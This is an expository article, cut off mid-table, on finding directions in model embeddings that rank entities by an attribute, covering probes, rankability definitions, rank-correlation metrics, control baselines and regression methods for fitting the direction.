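# Linear orderings in model embeddings: finding a direction that ranks entities by an attribute

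## Embeddings, directions and orderings

Neural networks represent words, names and images as lists of numbers, called vectors. In a linear ordering, things (the *entities*) line up by some quantity (the *attribute*) along a single direction in the space of these vectors. Animals may line up by size, cities by latitude, and photographs of faces by age. To look for a linear ordering, a researcher collects the network's vector for each entity, picks a direction, measures how far along it each entity lies, and compares the resulting order with the true one. Researchers have run this test on vectors for single words, on large language models and on image models, and they disagree about what a good result means.

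### Where embeddings come from

An *embedding* is the list of numbers a model uses to represent one input. It can be treated as a vector with *d* coordinates or as a point in *d*-dimensional space, where *d* is usually between a few hundred and several thousand. Different kinds of models compute these numbers in different ways.

Word-vector models are the simplest case. An algorithm goes through billions of words of text, tracks which words tend to occur together, and gives each word a vector so that words likely to co-occur end up close to each other (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018, *Semantic projection*). *Semantic projection* uses vectors from GloVe, a widely used model of this type, with 300 coordinates per word and training text of about 42 billion words from the web. The result is a lookup table with one vector per word, regardless of context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a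 sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit" (an example from Barenholtz, 2026, *World Properties without World Models*). For a name of several words, Barenholtz averages the vectors of the words.

An image encoder is a network that computes a vector from a picture's pixels instead of looking it up in a table, so even a new photograph gets an embedding. Many current encoders cut the picture into small patches and compute a vector for each. A common way to get one vector for the whole picture, used in *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026), is to average the patch vectors.

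A language model first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, and each layer recomputes every token's vector using the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. A model with 32 layers produces 33 vectors for every token, counting the starting one, and a researcher has to choose among them.

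A name's embedding also depends on the choice of token, because most names span several. Barenholtz found that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open language models, split 97% of the place and person names in one large collection into more than one token, with a median of three. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) feed each name to the model and save the hidden state at its last token, at every layer. The last token is the first point at which the model has the whole name. Its starting vector represents only the final fragment (the "eles" of "Los Angeles", say), so later layers have to build the representation of the whole entity. In a language model, "the embedding of Los Angeles" therefore means a hidden state at a particular token and layer.

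In nearly all of this work the model is *frozen*, meaning that researchers don't change its weights (the internal numbers set during training) after training ends, so its embeddings stay the same too. Otherwise, a good ordering might be one the researcher had just trained into the model.

### From a direction to a ranking

A *direction* in embedding space is a vector **w** of length 1, also known as a *unit vector*: the squares of its coordinates add up to 1. The *projection* of an embedding **x** onto **w** is their dot product,

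**w** · **x** = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

which is a single number. Geometrically it is the position of the point's shadow on a line that runs through the origin in the direction **w**. Since every entity gets one number, sorting the numbers gives a ranking. A direction that serves this purpose is a *rank axis*, a term from Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*.

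Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Suppose a model has given five animals the embeddings in the table (the numbers are invented).

| Animal | Embedding | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0, 1) | Score along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Cat | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Dog | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Horse | (5, 2) | 5 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Elephant | (7, 4) | 7 | 4 | 8.0 |

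The scores along (1, 0) rise from mouse to elephant, so this direction orders the animals by size. Along (0, 1), the cat scores lowest, the mouse ties with the horse, the dog scores above both, and only the elephant is in its correct place, at the top.

The direction (0.8, 0.6) also ranks the animals correctly, though it gives them different scores. So does any direction between about 27 degrees below the first axis and 45 degrees above it, so this small space has a range of "size directions" rather than a single one. Fixing the length at 1 is a convention, since the vector (2, 0) gives twice the scores of (1, 0) and the same order. The sign does matter, because (−1, 0) ranks the animals from largest to smallest.

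Directions are useful because the distance between two animals combines everything the embedding holds about them. The horse in the table is nearer to the dog (a distance of about 2.2) than to the elephant (about 2.8), yet along (1, 0) it is exactly halfway between them. Grand and colleagues give the example of dolphins and alligators, which are similar in size but differ in intelligence and in how dangerous they are. Three directions can express all three comparisons, which a single overall distance cannot do. For size, Grand and colleagues subtract the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" and project animals onto the line between the two.

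Size ran along the first coordinate in the example only for convenience. There is no reason to expect this in real word vectors, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why. We can apply an invertible linear transformation to the word vectors of any model that uses them and build the inverse into the weights that come next. The new model behaves identically, but every coordinate now represents something different. A researcher therefore has to search among all directions, without favoring the coordinate axes.

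### Probes and held-out entities

The usual tool for finding such a direction is a *probe*, a small model that predicts some property from frozen embeddings. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the probe and the original network as separate models. The original network is trained once and then only supplies embeddings. The probe is trained on a second dataset, which labels each embedding with a property such as part of speech, latitude or year of death. Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) is an early example. It attaches a linear classifier to each layer of a network and blocks the classifiers' gradients from reaching the network.

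A linear probe for a numerical attribute predicts **w** · **x** + b from an embedding **x**, where the researcher fits the weights **w** and the constant b to the labels. Since b moves every prediction by the same amount, it does not affect the order. The vector **w**, scaled to length 1, is a candidate rank axis.

A probe can correctly rank the entities it was fitted on for reasons that have little to do with the attribute. As a direction turns through a full circle in the plane, it ranks the five animals in 18 different orders, ignoring ties, out of a possible 120. Finding the order by size among those 18 is therefore at least mildly informative. If each animal had four coordinates instead of two, there would be a direction for each of the 120 orders, including alphabetical order, unless the points happened to fall in a special arrangement. A hidden state in Llama-2, the family of Meta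 language models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, has between 4,096 and 8,192 coordinates. With fewer entities than that, a perfect ranking of the entities used for fitting is close to guaranteed and therefore uninformative. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that even with tens of thousands of names, probes of this size can memorise a good deal.

To detect memorisation, researchers score the direction only on *held-out entities*, which were not used to fit it. A direction that merely memorised its training names could place these new names correctly only by luck. For instance, Gurnee and Tegmark's collection has 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. Barenholtz reran their analysis with word vectors and used about 7,000 of each only for scoring.

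### The linear representation hypothesis

It is not obvious that a trained network should keep anything along straight lines. The idea that it does is the *linear representation hypothesis*, and its modern form comes from Elhage and colleagues. They call a representation linear if each *feature*, meaning roughly a property of the input, has its own direction, and if the embedding is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

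**x** = x₁**W**₁ + x₂**W**₂ + …

Here **W**₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how much of it is present. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition had conflated two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly, meaning that they add up and that a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. The scaling matters most for orderings, because if size is a feature of this kind, the embedding of a bigger animal lies further along the size direction.

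*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the phrase to a 1976 cognitive science paper, which used it for the idea that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. The survey counted 612 papers with the term as of December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

Because so many people use the hypothesis, it has come to mean different things. The survey uses a distinction that Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew in his 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak form holds that networks represent some of their features as directions, and the strong form holds that they represent all of them that way. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form much more speculative. Researchers have reported counterexamples to the strong form, such as representations of the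 days of the week that lie on a circle.

The weak form has a different problem. Almost nothing could count against it, because any feature found to lack a direction can be left out of the "some" features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and data for every claim. That seems right for orderings too, since "at layer 20 of this model, one direction ranks these 34 animals by size" is much easier to check than "language models represent size linearly".

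Ranking entities also tests only part of the hypothesis. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish *linear representation* (the network embeds its features linearly) from *linear accessibility* (a linear decoder can recover them). Projection onto a rank axis is a linear decoder, so a successful ranking is evidence of linear accessibility.

### Why an order is harder than a yes or no

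Gurnee and Tegmark point out that most of the early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis concerned features that are either present or absent, or that fall into a few categories. A direction and a threshold are enough to represent a yes-or-no concept. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses data on animals to find, for each attribute, the direction that best separates the animals that have it from those that lack it. It sets the threshold midway between the two groups' average projections onto that direction.

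We can apply that rule to the five animals, labeling only the horse and the elephant "large" and using the direction (0.8, −0.6). The scores are −0.4 for the mouse, 1.0 for the cat, 0.6 for the dog, 2.8 for the horse and 3.2 for the elephant. The large animals average 3.0 and the small ones 0.4, so the threshold is 1.7, which classifies all five animals correctly. But correct classification doesn't guarantee the right order within each group, and this direction wrongly ranks the cat above the dog in size.

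A direction ranks entities correctly if each entity's score along it is higher than the score of the entity before it in the true order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) states the condition this way, with a minimum gap between neighbours. Ranking five animals requires four such inequalities, and ranking a thousand cities requires 999. If all of them hold, every more distant pair is in order too. When people have sorted items into levels rather than ranked them individually, as with texts graded by difficulty, the condition is looser because items on the same level may fall in any order. Even so, *Educational Cone Model in Embedding Vector Spaces* (2025) says that an ideal direction for difficulty is often unrealistic. In practice, researchers accept partial agreement with the true order, which they usually measure with a rank correlation.

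### Why researchers look for orderings

Some of the interest is practical. Sonthalia and colleagues imagine a photo app that computes a direction from one picture of a child and one of an elderly person, then uses it to sort selfies by apparent age.

Researchers look for such directions partly because they disagree about what language models learn. Gurnee and Tegmark describe two views. On one, a model trained to predict the next token learns a huge collection of correlations between words. On the other, compressing its training text leads it to form a more compact and coherent *world model*, with places laid out as on a map and people along a timeline. Asking the model questions will not easily settle this, because either kind of system could answer correctly. If a researcher can compute latitude or year of death from the hidden states with just a dot product, that looks like evidence of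 structured knowledge inside the model, and Gurnee and Tegmark take it that way. They call such representations basic ingredients of a world model, but don't call them a complete one.

Barenholtz has a simpler explanation. Texts about neighbouring places share words for language, culture and weather, and texts about contemporaries share the vocabulary of their era. A system that tracked only which words occur together would therefore place neighbours close to each other, and a probe could find something like a map in it. Static word vectors make this testable, because a name is represented only by the average of its words' vectors. Any order a probe finds in them was available from word associations alone, so a language model's ordering is evidence of something more only if a probe recovers the order better from the model than from static vectors.

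## When an embedding counts as ordered, and how agreement is scored

### Two definitions

Sonthalia and colleagues give a formal definition, written for image encoders but usable for any embedding. Let f(x) be the embedding of an entity x, and A(x) its true value on the attribute. The embedding is *rankable* for A over a dataset if some unit vector **v** satisfies this condition for every two entities x₁ and x₂ in the dataset:

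if A(x₁) ≥ A(x₂), then **v** · f(x₁) ≥ **v** · f(x₂).

The vector **v** is then the rank axis. Whether a rank axis exists depends on both the dataset and the network, because adding a single entity can leave no direction that ranks every entity correctly, even if one existed before.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict about ties. If two people are the same age, each is at least as old as the other, so their projections must be exactly equal. Adience, one of the photo collections that Sonthalia and colleagues use, sorts faces into eight age groups, so its thousands of faces could have at most eight different projections. The definition is also too lenient, because it accepts a direction that gives every entity the same score. Such a direction always exists when there are no more entities than dimensions. The useful version requires entities with higher values to have strictly higher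 projections, and allows ties to fall in any order.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, define something stronger. They study numeric properties such as a person's birth year or a town's population. In a *monotonic representation* there is one vector **u** such that, for any three entities h, i and j with values in descending order,

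**x**_h − **x**_j = α_hj **u** and **x**_i − **x**_j = α_ij **u**, with α_hj > α_ij > 0.

In words, the step from one entity to another with a higher value is always a positive multiple of **u**, and the step is longer when the value is higher still. Read literally, this puts all the entities on one line. A physicist born in 1902 and an actress born in 1924 could differ only along **u**, with no other direction to encode their professions. The five animals from the earlier example don't meet this condition, since the step from mouse to horse is (4, 0) and the step from mouse to elephant is (6, 2), and neither is a multiple of the other. They can still be ranked by size, because rankability constrains only their projections onto **u**.

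Heinzerling and Inui take the hidden state of one entity, add increasing multiples of a fitted direction, and check whether the number in the model's answer rises. Their definition fits these edited states, which lie on a line by construction, but they don't test whether real entities lie on a line. Rankability is the more realistic condition for the arrangement of many different entities.

### Why fitting an order is not enough

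Rankability requires only that a suitable direction exists, and in high dimensions one nearly always does. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, calculated how many orderings different directions can produce. In Cover's example, an art judge rates n paintings on d numerical qualities and ranks them by a weighted average. The weights act as a rank axis, and different weights give different rankings.

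The count rests on ties. For any two entities, the directions that give them equal scores are those at right angles to the line joining them, and they form a hyperplane (in the plane, just a line). The hyperplanes for all the pairs cut the space of directions into regions, and all the directions in one region give the same order. So the number of orders, Q(n, d), is the number of regions. Adding one more entity to n existing ones adds n hyperplanes, and each of them splits Q(n, d − 1) regions in two. Therefore

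Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1).

Two entities have two orders, and so does any number of entities on a line (forwards and backwards). The rest follows. In the plane, three entities have 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 orders and four have 6 + 3 × 2 = 12. Smith (2014), who rediscovered the formula before finding Cover's paper, tabulated many more values, including these:

| Entities | All possible orders | Available in 2 dimensions | In 3 dimensions | In 4 dimensions |
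|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 72 | 120 |
| 6 | 720 | 30 | 172 | 480 |

These numbers hold for points in *general position*, meaning points without special alignments such as three on a line or two pairs on parallel lines. The five animals had 18 orders instead of 20 because the line from mouse to elephant is parallel to the line from cat to horse, so the same direction ties both pairs.

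The positions of the points affect which orders are possible, but not how many. If four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, any of them can come first. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no direction ranks it first or last. For example, if a whale's embedding lay in the middle of the other animals' embeddings, no direction would rank the whale as the largest.

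If n points in d dimensions are in general position and n is at most d + 1, some direction will produce each of the n! possible orders. Choosing a direction means choosing d numbers, and fixing the gaps between n scores takes n − 1 linear equations, which always have a solution under these conditions. The researcher can therefore choose the spacing as well as the order. For example, fifty animals in a 300-dimensional space, the size of the GloVe word vectors, can be ranked in any of about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, so we know that a "size direction" exists for them before looking at their vectors.

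Cover's result also gives the share of all orders that some direction can produce when there are more entities. For n entities in d dimensions, this share equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 tails in n − 2 coin flips, where the coins come up heads with probability 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/n. In 300 dimensions, the share is over 99% for 302 animals and less than one in a million for 320. A perfect order of 320 animals would therefore be evidence that the embedding encodes the attribute, even without held-out entities. But orders found in practice are imperfect, and approximate agreement is much easier to get by chance. If we gave 600 entities random values and fitted them by ordinary least-squares regression on 300 coordinates, the fit would explain about half the variance in those values.

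In practice, Sonthalia and colleagues also score the axis on held-out images. The score measures how well an axis learned from some entities orders new ones, whereas the definition only classifies a fixed dataset as ordered or not.

### Spearman, Kendall and pairwise accuracy

Suppose six held-out entities have true ranks 1 to 6, and a rank axis gives them ranks 2, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 5. The axis has swapped the bottom two with each other and the top two with each other.

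*Spearman correlation*, written ρ, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on the ranks instead of the raw values. Without ties, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1)),

where D is the difference between an entity's two ranks. Here four entities are one place off, so Σ D² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886.

*Kendall's tau* is calculated from pairs of entities. Six entities form 15 pairs. The axis orders 13 of them correctly (*concordant* pairs) and 2 incorrectly (*discordant* pairs). Tau is the difference between these counts divided by the total number of pairs, or (13 − 2)/15 = 0.733. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in the right order, 13/15 or 87%. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so a ranking that scores higher on one also scores higher on the other. A random ranking scores about 0 on Spearman and Kendall and about 50% on pairwise accuracy.

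| Predicted ranks | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 15 of 15 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5 | 0.886 | 0.733 | 13 of 15 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0.829 | 0.733 | 13 of 15 |
| 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | −0.429 | −0.200 | 6 of 15 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 of 15 |

Because Spearman squares the rank differences, placing one entity two places off lowers the correlation more than swapping two neighbours. For example, the ranking 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 has a lower Spearman correlation than 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5, although both get two pairs wrong. The measures also use different scales, so a Kendall's tau of 0.73 in one paper and a Spearman correlation of 0.89 in another may describe the same ranking. Sonthalia and colleagues use Spearman as their main measure.

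### Ties

Projections are continuous, so they almost never tie, but true values often do, as when thousands of faces share eight age groups. Spearman correlation normally gives tied entities the average of the ranks they occupy. Even an axis that orders the groups perfectly then scores below 1, because it gives different ranks to entities in the same group. With many entities in k groups of equal size, the highest possible Spearman correlation is √(1 − 1/k²). This limit hardly matters for eight groups (0.99) or five (0.98), but it is only 0.87 for a yes-or-no attribute.

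Kendall's tau has several variants for ties, and they can disagree. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give an example from machine translation, where researchers check automatic quality scores against human ones. The human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One automatic metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, which gets all the ties right and swaps the top two. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which never reverses a pair but breaks all six ties. The common variant tau-b divides the difference between concordant and discordant pairs by

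√((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)),

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ counts pairs tied only in the true values and T₂ those tied only in the predictions. It rates the two metrics almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues prefer a pairwise accuracy that counts a correctly predicted tie as a success, which gives 0.93 and 0.60.

Their choice makes sense for translations, where a tie usually means that the two are equally good. For a rank axis, it is usually better to leave tied pairs out. Two people in the same age group may be several years apart, so it isn't an error for the axis to separate them. With tied pairs left out, the ranking 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gets a perfect score, as it should for an axis that never puts a lower level above a higher one.

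### Order and value

Many papers on language models report R² instead of a rank measure. Heinzerling and Inui define it in the usual way:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is an entity's target value (in their case the number that the model itself gives when asked), ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the mean of the target values. A perfect probe gets 1, a probe that always predicts the mean gets 0, and a probe that does worse than that gets a negative score.

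Unlike rank measures, R² depends on the size of the errors. Suppose six people were born in 1900, 1920, 1940, 1960, 1980 and 2000, and a probe places each of them a century too early. The order is perfect, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but R² is about −7.6. Rank measures also stay the same under any increasing rescaling. For example, replacing populations with their logarithms changes no ranks, so a high Spearman correlation doesn't show whether equal steps along an axis correspond to equal differences in population or equal percentage changes.

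A probe can also score a high R² while ranking most entities wrongly, which is easier to miss. For example, suppose six towns have populations of 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 5 million, and a probe predicts the largest exactly but predicts 50,000, 40,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 for the others. Its R² is 0.9998 because nearly all the variance comes from one town, but its Spearman correlation is −0.14. Pearson correlation has the same weakness. When Deutsch and colleagues added a single extreme point to a noisy set of scores, they got a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Kendall's tau of 0.82.

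A claim that an embedding ranks entities has to be tested with a rank measure, and also with R² if the claim is that the embedding encodes years or kilometres, with the right distances between entities. For attributes with a few huge values, such as population, R² on the raw numbers is a very poor measure of order.

### What to compare a score with

Whether a Spearman correlation of 0.6 on held-out entities is impressive depends on how high the correlation would be without a trained network, or without any real link between embeddings and labels. Researchers check this by repeating the measurement with one of the two removed.

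The easiest control is to randomly reassign the labels (the true values) among the entities, then refit the probe and score it again. The embeddings and the probe stay the same, so the drop in score measures how much the result depends on each entity having its own value. Heinzerling and Inui ran this control on a Llama 2 model whose hidden states have 5,120 coordinates, with 1,000 entities for each property. With fewer entities than coordinates, an unrestricted linear fit could have matched any values. They restricted the regression to a few components, and it found nothing predictive when the labels were shuffled.

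Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and training the probes to predict it from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and random accuracy *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The latter's 0.1-point gain in accuracy on real parts of speech may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

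Those random labels were learnable only because the test sentences reused words from training. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to such a task is a pure lookup table, which repeats the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. The held-out entities in a ranking test are all new, so a lookup table doesn't help and the shuffled score should be close to zero. If it isn't, the researcher has probably made a mistake, such as scoring the entities used for fitting. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a paper on video models, cautions that a control bound to score at chance is not evidence on its own.

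Repeated shuffles are still worth running because they show how high a probe can score by chance. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies 100 shuffles to probes on models of brain recordings. A probe for telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670. The shuffled scores averaged 0.517, but about one in ten was at least as high as the real score. A probe for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people scored 0.860, and no shuffle reached that score.

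Trying more layers also raises the chance of a high score by luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether medical answers are correct. Their AUROC is the pairwise accuracy over pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so chance is 0.5. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer of one model reached 0.622. The scores with real labels, between 0.710 and 0.770, are still well above that. A researcher who reports the best of 33 layers should compare it with the best layer under shuffled labels, not with the average.

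Beating the shuffle is only weak evidence that an embedding encodes the attribute, because shuffling breaks every connection between entities and labels, including accidental ones. If the older buildings in a collection mostly have French names, a probe that detects French names will order the buildings by age and beat the shuffle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nonetheless treats high selectivity (a large margin over the shuffle) as a sign that the representation encodes the attribute.

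To isolate what training contributed, researchers keep the real labels and replace the encoder with an untrained copy that has the same architecture but random weights. The copy usually scores above zero, because even a random network passes on much of its input. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore use untrained encoders as their lower bound. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes linear probes on a network trained to construct molecules, with 32,054 molecules in the test. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. For molecular size and weight, the untrained network did slightly better. The probes could predict these properties, but the information they used came from the architecture and the way the molecules were fed in.

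How much of the network to randomise depends on which part of training the comparison is meant to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) revisits Gurnee and Tegmark's test of whether language models encode the locations of places, using the small model Pythia-160m. It keeps the trained starting vectors of the tokens and randomises only the layers above them, repeating this 100 times. Probes on the last layer of these partly randomised models reach an R² of about 0.38. Because the starting vectors are also a product of training, this comparison isolates what training adds in the later layers, while a fully random network would test the effect of all the training.

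Simple features of the input can also serve as a baseline, without any network. *Have I Seen Enough?* uses probes to predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question, and compares them with a probe that uses only brightness, contrast and motion. That baseline probe scored between 0.58 and 0.66, where chance is 0.5, so a score of 0.65 from a probe on a video model would be very little evidence about the model.

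Shuffled labels and untrained encoders show how low a score could be. To see how high it could go, researchers first change the probe. Sonthalia and colleagues train a small nonlinear network on the same frozen embeddings. If this network orders new images much better than the rank axis does, the embedding holds information about the order that doesn't lie along a straight line. If the two perform similarly, a straight line captures most of what the network can find, though the network may miss some patterns because it learns from limited data.

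The remaining step is to unfreeze the encoder and train it on the attribute itself, which is called *fine-tuning*. The result indicates how well this architecture could learn the attribute from these images, regardless of what the original embedding holds. For the sideways tilt of a head, the rank axis reached a Spearman correlation of 0.218, the nonlinear probe 0.326 and the fine-tuned encoders 0.859, averaged over seven encoders. The tilt is therefore plainly visible in the photographs, but the frozen embeddings don't hold it in a form that either probe can recover well.

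The fine-tuned score, which Sonthalia and colleagues call an upper bound, is only the best result their training reached. On two collections of crowd photographs ranked by number of people, fine-tuning scored lower than the simple rank axis on frozen embeddings (0.689 against 0.734 on one, and 0.840 against 0.869 on the other). These collections have only 300 and 400 training images, and retraining a whole encoder on so few probably led to overfitting. Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that they may not always have found the best fine-tuned model. A rank axis may therefore come close to the fine-tuned score because the axis is very good or because the fine-tuning was poor.

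## Ways to find the direction

The size direction of the five animals was easy to see on paper, but finding a direction in a space with thousands of coordinates requires a procedure. The procedures differ mainly in how much the researcher must already know about the entities. The simplest needs only a pair of opposite words. Others need examples from both ends of the scale, exact values, or comparisons between pairs, and a few work without any labels.

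### Opposite words and opposite prompts

Grand and colleagues' size direction is the vector for "large" minus the vector for "small", so it uses no information about any animal. It relies on the two words differing mainly in size, but their vectors also differ in other ways because the words appear in phrases such as "small talk" and "at large".

Grand and colleagues reduce the effect of any one word by using three words for each end of the scale (large, big and huge against small, little and tiny) and averaging the nine possible differences. The result equals the mean of the three "large" vectors minus the mean of the three "small" ones. A single pair of words gives only a rough estimate of the direction. The difference for one pair had an average cosine of 0.533 with the mean of the other eight, which corresponds to an angle of nearly 60 degrees.

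The same idea works for images if a model embeds text and images in one space, as CLIP models do (they are trained to match images with their captions). Sonthalia and colleagues use either the embedding of a single text prompt as the direction or the difference between the embeddings of two prompts that describe opposite extremes. Taking the difference should help because it cancels whatever the two prompts share. They searched through 500 single prompts and 100 pairs, all written by a GPT model, and even the best ranked images much worse than regression on labelled images did. Choosing the best prompt or pair by its score also requires labelled images, although computing each direction does not.

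### A low group and a high group

Examples of the two extremes can replace the words. Sonthalia and colleagues take one set of images from the low end of the scale and one from the high end, average the embeddings within each set, and subtract:

**v** = (**m**_high − **m**_low) / ‖**m**_high − **m**_low‖,

where **m** is a set's average embedding and ‖ ‖ means length. The images don't need exact labels, so a web search for photos of children and of elderly people could supply them. Sometimes a single image from each end gives a useful axis.

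For the five animals, the mouse is the low group and the elephant is the high group. Elephant minus mouse is (7, 4) − (1, 2) = (6, 2). Projecting the animals onto (6, 2) gives 10 for the mouse, 14 for the cat, 24 for the dog, 34 for the horse and 50 for the elephant, which is the right order.

It helps to choose two entities at opposite extremes of the attribute, because the difference between their embeddings reflects everything that distinguishes them, and the attribute has to outweigh the rest. The cat and the dog are neighbours in size, and dog minus cat gives the direction (1, 2), which wrongly ranks the mouse above the cat. In this small example, all four pairs of neighbours produce a tie or an error, while the other six pairs give the right order.

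Larger groups help too, since the quirks of individual entities average out, but systematic differences between the groups remain. For example, if most of the photos of elderly people are black and white, the axis will partly rank pictures by colour.

### Ridge regression

If the researcher knows the attribute's value for every training entity, regression can use all of them. *Ridge regression* finds the weights **w** that minimise

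Σ (yᵢ − **w** · **x**ᵢ)² + λ‖**w**‖²,

the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty on long weight vectors, whose strength is λ. We can leave out the constant b if we first subtract the averages from the embeddings and the values. Gurnee and Tegmark use the closed-form solution

**w** = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY,

where A has one row per entity, Y holds the attribute values and I is the identity matrix. Their Y has two columns for places, latitude and longitude, so the formula gives two directions at once.

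The part AᵀY is a sum of embeddings, each multiplied by how far its entity's value lies above or below the average. It points from entities with low values towards entities with high ones. If half the entities have the value "low" and the other half "high", AᵀY is parallel to the difference between the two groups' mean embeddings. The inverse matrix then corrects for coordinates that vary together.

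If we number the five animals 1 to 5 by size, AᵀY is (15, 5), which happens to be parallel to elephant minus mouse. The second coordinate gets some weight because larger animals tend to have higher values on it. With λ = 0 (ordinary least squares), the direction is parallel to (39, −1), almost exactly along the first axis, because the second coordinate adds very little to the prediction of size once the first is known. As λ grows, the direction turns towards (15, 5), by about 20 degrees in total, and every direction on the way ranks the animals correctly.

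The penalty is necessary when there are fewer entities than coordinates. In that case AᵀA has no inverse, and without the penalty infinitely many weight vectors fit the training values perfectly. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by *leave-one-out cross-validation* on the training entities, which means leaving out one entity, fitting the probe to the others, recording the error on the one left out, and repeating this for every entity. For ridge regression, a single fit to all the training entities gives all these errors, because the error for a left-out entity equals its error in the full fit divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the matching diagonal entry of A(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀ.

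Sonthalia and colleagues fit their linear regression by gradient descent instead. They try 30 random combinations of settings, including the strength of a similar penalty, and keep the one with the best Spearman correlation on validation images. This selects the penalty by how well the predictions rank the images, whereas leave-one-out selection normally uses squared error.

### Partial least squares

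*Partial least squares*, which Heinzerling and Inui use, builds the direction in steps. The first component is the unit vector whose projections have the largest covariance with the target, and it is parallel to AᵀY. The method then subtracts the part of the embeddings that the projections onto this component can predict, and repeats the step on the remainder. After k rounds, it predicts the target from an entity's scores on the k components.

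Heinzerling and Inui write the scores as T = AW and approximate A by TPᵀ and Y by AWCᵀ. W holds the weights for the k components, P is used to rebuild the embeddings from the scores, and C holds each component's contribution to the prediction. The prediction is still linear in the embedding, so any number of components combine into a single rank axis, WCᵀ. For the five animals, this axis is (15, 5) with one component and the same as the least-squares axis with two.

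The older alternative is to regress the attribute on the first k *principal components* of the embeddings. The first component is the direction along which the embeddings vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The components come from the embeddings alone, so the top ones may have nothing to do with the attribute. When Gurnee and Tegmark tried this, the first several components separated different types of entity, and the probe needed more components to predict places and dates.

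Heinzerling and Inui needed 2 to 17 partial least squares components, compared with the 50 to 100 principal components they attribute to Gurnee and Tegmark, and they conclude that models represent numeric properties more simply than the earlier results suggested. The comparison supports this conclusion less than it appears to, because partial least squares uses the labels to choose its components, and any linear probe already predicts from a single direction. The number of components therefore depends partly on how quickly the method finds a good direction, and isn't a count of the dimensions the attribute occupies.

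### Raw values, logarithms or ranks

Regression assumes that equal steps along the axis correspond to equal steps in the target, so the choice of scale for the attribute matters. The table illustrates this for population, giving the weight of each of five towns in the sum AᵀY, scaled so that the largest town has a weight of 1.

| Population | Target: raw population | Target: logarithm | Target: rank |
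|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.25 | −0.54 | −1 |
| 1,100 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0 |
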